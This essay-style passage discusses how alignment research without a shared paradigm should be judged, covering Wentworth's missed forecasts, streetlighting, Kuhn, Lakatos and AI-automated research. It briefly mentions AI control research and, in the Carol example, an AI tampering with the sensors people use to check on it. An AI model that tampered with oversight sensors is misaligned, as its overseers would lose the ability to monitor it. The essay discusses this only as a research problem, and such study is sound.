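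### "Maybe 3" paradigms away

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, described a conversation with Wentworth in *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, posted no later than June 2024. A few months earlier, he had asked Wentworth whether natural abstraction was a good paradigm. Wentworth said no, but thought it was likely to produce one closer to the right paradigm for alignment. Arnold asked how many paradigms away the right one was, and Wentworth answered, "Like, I dunno, maybe 3?"

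The number is a casual guess and doesn't strictly contradict the 2021 forecast, which was for a workable paradigm rather than the right one. But it is hard to reconcile with the forecast's timing, because three successive paradigms would have to arrive within the ten years or so that Wentworth considered likely if AI progress slowed. After more than two years, he still would not call his own work a good paradigm.

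Arnold drew a test from the conversation. Someone judging a line of alignment research should ask whether it seems tractable now and also whether it is likely to open up better paradigms later. He illustrated this with a dispute he half remembered between Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt about AI control, which is research on getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In Arnold's version, Greenblatt thought control could help fairly soon, while Wentworth thought it dealt with a tractable part of the problem that would not lead to anything deeper. (Greenblatt didn't remember the conversation but found it plausible.)

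The test captures something that a count of solved problems would miss. The fluid theory of electricity would have passed it, because it led to the Leyden jar. But people can only be sure in hindsight that a theory passes. A researcher who applies the test to current work is making another forecast, and Arnold was unsure whether anyone could make it accurately. The test also favours ambitious theory, since nobody can show that an agenda will not lead to something better.

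One commenter proposed a firmer standard, that solving a recognised problem establishes a paradigm. The commenter argued that people with different theories can still agree that something doesn't work, and when somebody makes it work, the others have to concede that it does, whatever they think of that person's theory. Kuhn's account of early electricity supports this, and so does the plan to build an image editor that ordinary people would want to use. Another commenter suggested asking whether the value of a line of research depends on its assumptions being right or comes largely from discovering where they are wrong.

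### Looking for the next foothold

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, posted on December 31, 2025, Wentworth called natural latents a "major foothold" and wrote that they were arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell now had to find the next one, a search he described as wide open and very exploratory. He gave no new odds or dates. In 2021, he had privately estimated that the core concepts would be ready around the end of 2024.

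He did say precisely what was missing. Natural latents identify which information about a system matters elsewhere, but not how to represent it, what laws connect the high-level quantities once they are found, or how to reconstruct a plausible low-level state from a high-level description. He also wanted to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether any natural abstraction can take this form. He understood even less about how networks represent what they learn.

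Some commenters questioned his premises. One thought that diagrams of boxes and lines are common because people can't keep track of many interactions at once. Chemists don't draw a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to understand. If that is right, the diagrams may reveal more about human minds than about the world, which is a serious problem for his search for concepts that any mind would use.

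Another commenter objected to singular learning theory, to which Wentworth had left the work on selection theorems. In its basic form, the theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network, while gradient descent searches only near its current position. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. The number of steps a local search needs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so in practice it would never find this solution. If the same solution can be learned in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the number of steps grows exponentially only with the size of the largest piece. The order in which a network can learn things therefore matters, and the basic theory leaves it out. The commenter had not fully worked out or tested this argument, and still thought the theory was a helpful starting point.

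The most direct criticism, about pace, came from a reader who had followed the work less closely since mid-2024. The reader wrote that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to his own statements about how close he was, and quoted the estimate that he and Lorell needed to be three to four times as productive. The reader thought they had jumped from a few examples straight to a general theory of abstraction, a mistake Francis Bacon warned against, and had probably produced something too simple to be useful. A second commenter agreed, comparing the search for one formula for good concepts to the search for one formula for a strong economy, and guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The first critic strongly disagreed and ranked Wentworth third among thinkers on the philosophy of alignment.

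Wentworth's rule for changing strategy had also become less definite. At the end of 2024, he wrote that if the excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown, AGI was probably about ten years off, and he expected an AI winter within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, AI might be able to improve itself without help in two to three years. The point 18 to 24 months before that falls between December 2024 and June 2026. No AI winter has come, but in the 2025 update Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell mostly planned to stay with foundational work "until very late in the game", even if time was short. A reader asked how his timelines had changed and suggested that about five years now seemed plausible.

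Other people have been slow to join Wentworth. Shallow Review lists Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell in its entry on natural abstraction, and Eisenstat works from his own theory of condensation. Gretta Duleba, who used to run MIRI's communications team, started full-time technical research on the subject in January 2026. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026), she wrote that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave her about a week of material to study. She also found that he had many ideas he had "never properly written down or explained", and she planned to write them up. The weaker forecast was only that he would have a workable paradigm, and outsiders can't properly judge whether he does until somebody writes up those ideas.

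### What the miss shows

The table compares the forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. It includes two estimates that Wentworth made public only in 2022.

| Mark | Expected | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The field has a shared roadmap and tools | About December 2026 | Wentworth largely gave up hope of this in 2024 |
| Wentworth has a workable paradigm | About December 2026 | He has one rigorous foothold and is looking for the next |
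| Efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate | First half of 2022 | Missed |
| Engineers use them for interpretability | After the demonstration | No demonstration to build on; the image editor failed |
| An instrument that measures abstractions | No separate date | Not built; it depends on an unproved theorem |
| Selection theorems, proved and tested | No separate date | Left mainly to researchers in singular learning theory |
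| The field converges on decoding networks (40% likely) | December 2023 to December 2024 | Not by Wentworth's account |
| Core concepts finished (private estimate) | About the end of 2024 | Several still missing |

The forecast for the field has almost certainly failed. Wentworth's personal forecast probably has too, although two months remain and he has usually posted his update in late December.

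One missed forecast based on a gut feeling is weak evidence. Suppose Wentworth would have given a paradigm within five years a 60% chance, which fits the better-than-even odds he gave a plan that relied heavily on it, and a sceptic would have given it 10%. The chance of a miss was then 40% on Wentworth's view and 90% on the sceptic's. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible should now give the sceptic's a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. That is a real change, but it concerns how quickly a paradigm would arrive, and the natural abstraction hypothesis could be true even if proving it takes thirty years.

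A successful forecast would also have been ambiguous. If alignment researchers had converged on decoding neural networks by 2026, the rise of language models might have caused this without help from a theory of abstraction. The smaller milestones were better tests because they concerned things Wentworth meant to build or prove himself. A working demonstration in 2022 would have been hard to attribute to luck, and its absence gave him a reason to lower his estimate of his own speed four years before the main forecast was due.

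## How research without a paradigm should be judged

At the end of 2024, Wentworth gave up hope that alignment would soon have a paradigm, and he blamed the way the field rewards its researchers. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argued that colleagues and funders favour people who make visible progress, and that visible progress is easiest on problems that don't matter much. If Wentworth is right, ordinary evaluation can do harm in a field like this one. His post joined a dispute that began around 2022 over what Kuhn's idea implies for judging research.

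### The case against rewarding visible results

A commenter on LessWrong took "preparadigmatic" to mean, among other things, that nobody has yet worked out what counts as good work. He placed alignment on a spectrum from mathematics to chemistry before atomic theory, well toward the chemistry end, and expected the field to eventually discard more than 80% of its output. The standards used today to evaluate work in such a field may eventually be discarded too.

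Wentworth adds a mechanism that could make the problem worse over time. He calls it *streetlighting*, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. In his example, two new researchers each get a few months of support. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob has small but tangible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying.

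This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year funders renew 80% of the people on easy problems but only 20% of those on hard ones, who have little to show. After three years, about 26 people remain on the easy problems (50 × 0.8³) and fewer than one on the hard ones (50 × 0.2³ = 0.4). This would happen even if no funder believed that easy problems were more valuable. Wentworth points out that the mechanism works the same way whether or not the easy problems are the right ones.

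He thinks researchers also steer themselves away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could do without accurate sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier within seconds. Afterward she justifies this by telling herself that her version of the problem might be a useful step, or that near-term AI systems might solve the rest. One commenter doubted that this happens much, since people in the field get credit for pointing out new difficulties.

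The selection argument is a good reason not to fund people by how much they produce, but it isn't a reason for funders to stop checking on them. Wentworth says Alice was right that she had no traction, so five more years of funding without checks would have kept her in the field without solving ELK. He proposes recruiting people who can get traction, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He thinks these people should form a community mostly separate from the current field, and cites the people at the ILIAD conference, many of whom he thought were making progress on the core problems.

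But someone has to judge who has traction, and in the post Wentworth does. He explains why visible output is a misleading sign of progress but offers no other sign that outsiders could use. A commenter who broadly agreed that good work might stay hard to recognise for years saw that this was a problem for funders, and said he had no solution.

### Replies to Wentworth

Leo Gao accepted that much alignment research is streetlighting but denied that this meant the field was failing. He compared it with AI research, which he thought was advancing alarmingly fast even though at least 90% of NeurIPS papers were useless for building general intelligence. For years, some language researchers had also dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding. Gao thought their view was reasonable but wrong, because progress on a hard problem often doesn't look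 like an attack on its core.

Wentworth answered that bad work is normal, but that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. He proposed testing whether a piece of research would stay relevant after somebody had solved the rest of the problem and several things had changed unpredictably. Gao replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. He said that many academics disliked GPT-2, and that almost nobody noticed the scaling laws paper when it came out, which described how language models improve with size and data. He also thought Wentworth's test would have been very hard to apply in advance. When GPT-2 wrote a passable news story about unicorns, nobody knew whether it was a first step toward general intelligence or an amusement.

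Their disagreement then narrowed. Wentworth said he didn't usually count interpretability as part of the mainstream work he was attacking, and that with about ten times as much time it might plausibly handle the core problems. But he dismissed most of four other areas that Gao listed:

- deliberately creating small examples of misaligned models in order to study them;
- finding out why networks generalise as they do (Wentworth made an exception here for singular learning theory);
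- building reward models that hold up when another system optimises hard against them;
- helping people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

He called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning an AI much smarter than people. Readers asked him why, but he had said in the post that he would not argue these cases there and had linked to essays by himself and Soares instead.

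Other replies objected to judging so much work from a distance. One commenter shared Wentworth's worries about the hard problems but complained that critics like him repeat the same general objection without connecting it to the details of a paper. The commenter had found that researchers often changed direction when somebody discussed their work with them on its own terms. Wentworth thought this would rarely help. He said writing on AI control seemed to have no underlying model, so he preferred to write for people who already felt something was wrong with it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, answered with a parody in which a physicist called John finds it easier to dismiss other people's research than to understand it.

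A self-described outsider turned the accusation of streetlighting around. Physicists make progress on hard problems, he suggested, partly because experiments tell them when a theory is wrong, and where experiments are lacking, as in string theory, physicists argue for decades about whether the work is worth funding. Some days he was tempted to think that the theorists were the ones under the streetlight, since a neat mathematical model gives an impression of rigour while leaving out the details that matter. (He said he didn't fully endorse this.)

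So each side can accuse the other of picking the convenient problem. An evaluator can't use streetlighting as a criterion without first knowing which problems matter, which is what the two sides disagree about. A later reviewer, who rated the post as harmful on balance, argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. For example, a 20% chance of solving a problem worth 1 unit is better than a 1% chance of solving a problem worth 10. With those chances, the hard problem becomes the better choice once the easy one is worth less than half a unit. The reviewer doesn't share Wentworth's belief that most of the easy problems are worth close to nothing.

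### Kwa's reading of Kuhn

Thomas Kwa thought that alignment researchers had drawn the wrong lesson from Kuhn. In his reading, a paradigm is an approach that has been shown to solve problems, and Kuhn says that it wins by solving a few that practitioners already consider acute. Researchers with different frames can all see such a success, so Kwa concluded that people in a preparadigmatic field should aim for research that is "generally recognized as impressive".

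Kwa mainly objected to Wentworth's advice that independent researchers should spend much of their effort explaining their frames. He argued that researchers do not arrive at a paradigm by talking until they all agree on some weighted average of their views. He wanted them to talk to other camps mainly to find out which problems those camps consider important, and then solve one of those problems with their own methods. He named five people to represent the camps: Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau. He later added that researchers first have to develop a frame far enough to solve something with it.

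This is a clever answer to the streetlight problem. If Soares's camp has to agree that a problem matters, researchers can't choose it merely because it is easy. Bau's and Leike's camps would have to agree too, so a theorist couldn't choose a problem that seems important only to people who accept the theory.

Kuhn's text gives Kwa a good deal of support. It contains the sentence he relies on, and Franklin's success with the Leyden jar fits his reading. The writers in the optical schools before Newton explained their views in whole books, and nothing in Kuhn's chapters on early science suggests that longer explanations would have merged the schools.

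Kwa goes further than Kuhn in two places. Kwa writes of an approach "proven to work", but for Kuhn a paradigm starts out as a promise. Kuhn also writes that practitioners have *come to* recognise certain problems as acute. Electricians could not have agreed in 1730 that the Leyden jar needed explaining, because it did not yet exist, and the fluid theorists' rivals had no reason to ask for it. Later, writing about revolutions in mature sciences, Kuhn adds that supporters of competing paradigms often disagree about which problems a candidate must solve, and that early supporters join partly on faith.

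Kwa's correction about developing a frame first covers part of this, but leaves open how long that may take and what a funder should look for in the meantime. Gao's examples raise the same difficulty, since almost nobody was impressed by the scaling laws paper at first. General recognition is a good sign that a paradigm has arrived, but it can come too late to help anyone decide whom to support.

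It is also uncertain whether alignment has any problem that all five camps would accept. Working out what a trained network is aiming at may be the best candidate. Wentworth listed it in 2021, it is close to ELK, and his exchange with Gao shows that both see some hope in interpretability. But Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody could yet name the central problem precisely. A camp that holds this view could reject every proposed problem, and a researcher following Kwa's advice would then have nothing to work on.

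### Is Apollo a better model?

Another objection is that alignment researchers should not be comparing themselves to early scientists at all. A commenter on LessWrong thought that the community had overrated the idea of preparadigmatic science in comparison with case studies of complex engineering such as the Apollo program. When somebody asked why, the answer gave five reasons:

- Not everyone accepts Kuhn's ideas, and they have little clear empirical support beyond the cases in his book. The commenter would have liked to see a study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely and tested them on data since the 1960s.
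- Words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstanding.
- AI safety is meant to produce a particular thing, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without shared frames may disagree about what progress is, whereas safety researchers mostly agree about the end and are confused about the means.
- Theories of agents will probably look more like biology than physics. More of the work will then come after researchers understand the outline and can talk to one another, but before they know the mechanisms well enough to get the properties they want.
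- Until recently there were no artificial agents to study, so nobody could develop theories of agency that made testable predictions. Kuhn's account may suit interpretability, which now has real systems to examine, better than alignment as a whole.

The third reason matters most for evaluation, because engineers can judge a machine without a shared theory if they share a specification. President Kennedy asked NASA to land a man on the Moon and return him safely by the end of the decade, and anyone could tell whether it had done so. "Good for humanity" is a much less definite goal, and Adam Shimi built his 2021 framework around the fact that researchers could not yet say what "well-behaved" should mean.

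Apollo's engineers could also rehearse. NASA flew its Moon rocket without a crew in 1967, sent three people around the Moon in 1968, and practised everything short of the final descent in May 1969. The engineers already had Newtonian mechanics, so they could calculate beforehand what a manoeuvre would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead compares alignment to a civilisation that wants to reach the Moon before it has calculus. Whether Apollo is a good model therefore depends on whether alignment has an equivalent of mechanics, which the comparison can't show.

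The comparison with engineering improves on Kuhn in one respect. Engineers break a large goal into parts that each have their own test, and researchers can do the same without a paradigm. Refine, for example, aimed to produce new researchers with radically different agendas. That target was specific enough for Shimi to count the program's successes, even though the field had no shared theory of alignment.

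### When no experiment can decide

A writer on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, asked in 2022 why people expected disagreements about alignment to be resolved at all. In an ordinary science, researchers test the different predictions of rival theories and eventually abandon a theory that keeps failing. Alignment researchers disagree largely about systems that don't exist yet, so they may never be able to run the deciding experiment, or may get only one chance if the first attempt to align a general AI has to succeed.

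The writer thought the biggest obstacle was disagreement about what evidence from today's systems shows about more powerful ones. At one extreme is the view that a method that aligns today's systems will also align more powerful ones, so alignment can proceed like any other science. At the other is the view that success on today's systems is no evidence about later ones. Most researchers fall in between. Two people can therefore see the same experiment succeed, and one will conclude that the problem is nearly solved while the other learns almost nothing.

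Engineers can ignore the assumptions behind a machine once they see it working, but the writer argued that alignment researchers have to examine theirs directly. Using a method isn't enough, because someone could prove many theorems about idealised agents without finding out whether the idealisation holds for real ones. The writer recommended stating each agenda's assumptions, organising teams to attack them, and holding conferences at which researchers question their own foundations. The writer no longer treated a paradigm as the goal, and asked researchers to agree on conditional statements of the form "if this agenda succeeds, it will have helped to align a general AI", even if they disagree about which agenda is best.

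This is a modest and useful standard, because rivals can agree on how valuable success would be even if they disagree on how likely it is. But the post is too pessimistic about evidence. An experiment on current systems can often show that one of a plan's assumptions is false now, even if it can't show that the plan will work for a superintelligence. If a theory claims to describe all agents, or all minds trained on the same world, a failure on an ordinary neural network counts against it.

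Two people at LessWrong later discussed how a community without such evidence decides which researchers are good. One described a circular process, like the one a search engine uses to rank web pages, in which researchers earn standing when people who already have standing approve of them. He wanted better reviews and debates, and warned that without enough practical tests, ordinary popularity would distort the judgments. The other was wary of making such rankings explicit, because people would learn to aim for a high rank. A commenter suggested checking the judges by taking results that researchers now consider real progress and looking up how highly the field rated them some years earlier. If the two ratings are only weakly related, funders should give the field's current opinions less weight.

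### Lakatos's test

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging research that doesn't depend on a community's approval. He thought the standard should apply to research programmes, each a series of theories that share a core set of assumptions. Researchers protect this core by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it whenever something goes wrong. Lakatos considered this acceptable because every programme faces contrary evidence from the start.

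In a *progressive* programme, each new version predicts something people would not otherwise have expected, and at least some of these predictions come true. In a *degenerating* one, the adjustments only explain facts that are already known, usually failures. One of Lakatos's examples of progress is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return at the end of 1758, which it did. His example of degeneration is Marxism, whose supporters explained only afterwards why each expected revolution had not happened.

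Lakatos's test suits alignment because people with different frames can usually agree on whether a stated prediction came true. For example, Adam Shai's group predicted a fractal and then found it inside a transformer. A reader who thinks that agent foundations is hopeless, or that language models are a dead end, could still accept that the fractal was there. Evaluators can apply the test to past results, whereas they would need to make a forecast to answer Raymond Arnold's question about whether a line of work will lead to better paradigms. Nora Ammann's scheme of maps, scenarios and plans helps evaluators describe what a project has produced, and they can then use Lakatos's test to judge whether the next version of the map led anyone to something new.

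The test also applies to Wentworth's postmortem. He had predicted that the field would soon gain a paradigm, and when it did not, he explained why. His explanation came after the failure and left the core idea untouched, which would be a mark of degeneration if the explanation had no new consequences, but it has two. If he is right, people with a physicist's training should see ways into the core problems that other newcomers miss, and a community mostly separate from the current field should keep more of them working on those problems. Somebody could check both predictions if they first defined "traction" and let people other than Wentworth recognise it. A reviewer already disputes one premise of the explanation, writing that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of the people who attend MATS.

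Lakatos's test has two weaknesses as a guide for funders. The first is that mathematical work may go years without predicting anything about the world. Within mathematics, a surprising theorem or a counterexample can partly take the place of a successful prediction, but it can't show that the definitions fit real systems. The second is that the test has no time limit. Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, because they can take decades to produce a successful prediction, and he accepted that a degenerating programme might recover. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected that without a time limit the test could never justify abandoning a programme, since one can always wait a little longer.

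Lakatos replied that people may stay with a failing programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing. He required a public record of its successes and failures, and thought research foundations could reasonably refuse to pay for a programme that kept failing. This would have been hard to apply to MIRI's private research between 2018 and 2020, because outsiders had no such record. His view suggests a practical compromise for the LTFF and other grantmakers. They could fund an unproven frame without asking for early results, but ask the researcher to write down what it should eventually predict and when they expect to know whether it does.

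### The core problems, defended again

In November 2025, a researcher writing as TsviBT made a new case for special treatment in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (TsviBT, 2025). He had spent about a decade on alignment and called it "pre-paradigm", meaning that no one is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. He also thought the most important problems tend to be illegible, so people who work on them should expect less funding, fewer jobs and fewer collaborators.

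TsviBT counts more research as searching under the streetlight than Wentworth does. He wrote that minds are large and full of parts that nobody yet knows how to think about, and that researchers who discuss only tidy empirical or mathematical questions will stumble around under the light. This seems to include some of the theorists whom Wentworth held up as an example. In the comments, TsviBT compared current research to trying to reach the Moon with ancient Greek technology. He likened most leading alignment work to making nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability research to learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses. He likened most agent foundations work to mathematicians amusing themselves, which leads to calculus, but only after a very long time. He thought there might be a better approach that nobody knows. A reader wanted him to debate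 this with an agent foundations researcher, and he was willing, but expected it to be frustrating because his position was mostly a guess about method.

He says that he gives this advice without evidence or justification, and that he doesn't know whether his mentoring has succeeded. The advice still includes a demanding form of evaluation. He tells beginners to propose complete designs for a safe and useful AI and then break them, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would, and to keep going until they find the fundamental reason each design can't work. He then tells them to generalise boldly, for example by claiming that no proposal can succeed without a certain feature, and to look for counterexamples.

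This requires no paradigm, and other people can follow it. If somebody publishes a proposal and a flaw in it, readers with different frames can check whether the flaw is real. A general claim about all proposals is also easy to attack, because one exception refutes it. But the exercise may make people good at rejecting things. Years earlier, a commenter had complained that MIRI-style researchers mostly thought one another's approaches were wrong, and that forums reward people much more for finding faults in others' paradigms than for offering useful ones. Not every objection is fatal, either. In reply to Wentworth, one researcher argued that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate fall well short of impossibility proofs, and that people often conclude iteration can't work because they stopped at the first obstacle.

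TsviBT's dismissal of mainstream work also had limits. He thought research that makes the risks of AI clear to more people might be more important than alignment research proper, because it could help slow the development of powerful AI. An experiment can therefore be worth funding even if it is the kind of work he criticized as searching under the streetlight. Funders who support both kinds of research need a different standard for each.

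### When AI does the research

By 2026 AI systems could do some alignment research themselves, at least where someone had defined success in a way a computer could measure. This changes the argument about streetlighting, because a human researcher adds less by producing visible results if an AI can try thousands of variations on a method and keep whatever improves the score. Human time is then worth relatively more on questions that have no score yet, such as what to measure and whether a higher score brings anyone closer to a safe AI. That strengthens Wentworth's case for supporting people who work on those questions. His selection effect may also get stronger, because researchers like Alice will look even less productive when AI multiplies the output of researchers like Bob.

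Automation weakens TsviBT's objection that ordinary science is too slow to solve alignment, because automated experiments would make some of that science much faster. But the same automation can speed up the building of more capable AI, so whether it helps depends on how fast the danger grows.

Many people hope that AI systems will eventually do the conceptual work as well. Wentworth lists this hope among Carol's excuses, and he thought the four areas Gao named would not help, even by making it possible to hand the work to AI. A commenter found this hard to understand for supervision, because anyone who hands research to an AI needs to oversee it. The commenter seems right, since the lack of standards that makes a human theorist's work hard to judge also applies to an AI's work, and an AI can produce far more of it.

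An AI's conceptual writing can be fluent, well organised and wrong in ways that few readers notice. Suppose half of the conceptual essays that reach a grantmaker are sound, and the grantmaker approves 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the empty ones. Four out of five approved essays are then sound. If AI makes plausible essays so easy to produce that only one in ten is sound, only about 31% of the essays the same grantmaker approves will be sound (0.08 / 0.26). To get back to four out of five without rejecting more of the sound essays, the grantmaker would have to approve only about one in 45 of the empty ones, which is hard in a field where experts disagree about which essays are empty.

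Machine-written text weakens the informal methods of evaluation most. An applicant to the LTFF in 2021 who could write convincingly about the problem had probably thought about it a good deal. Such writing is much weaker evidence of thought once a machine can produce it. Wentworth's advice to explain one's frames at length loses some of its value for the same reason. Kwa's advice to solve something that rivals care about is less affected, because a solution is harder to imitate than an explanation.

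A program can check every step of a formal proof, whoever wrote it, but not whether a defined quantity corresponds to what people mean by a goal or a concept. To judge that, evaluators still need predictions about real systems, small examples that could show a definition fails, and people from other camps who are willing to look for such failures. Researchers working on the hardest problems can reasonably ask for more time before they face these checks, but they have less reason than they had in 2018 to ask to be trusted without them.
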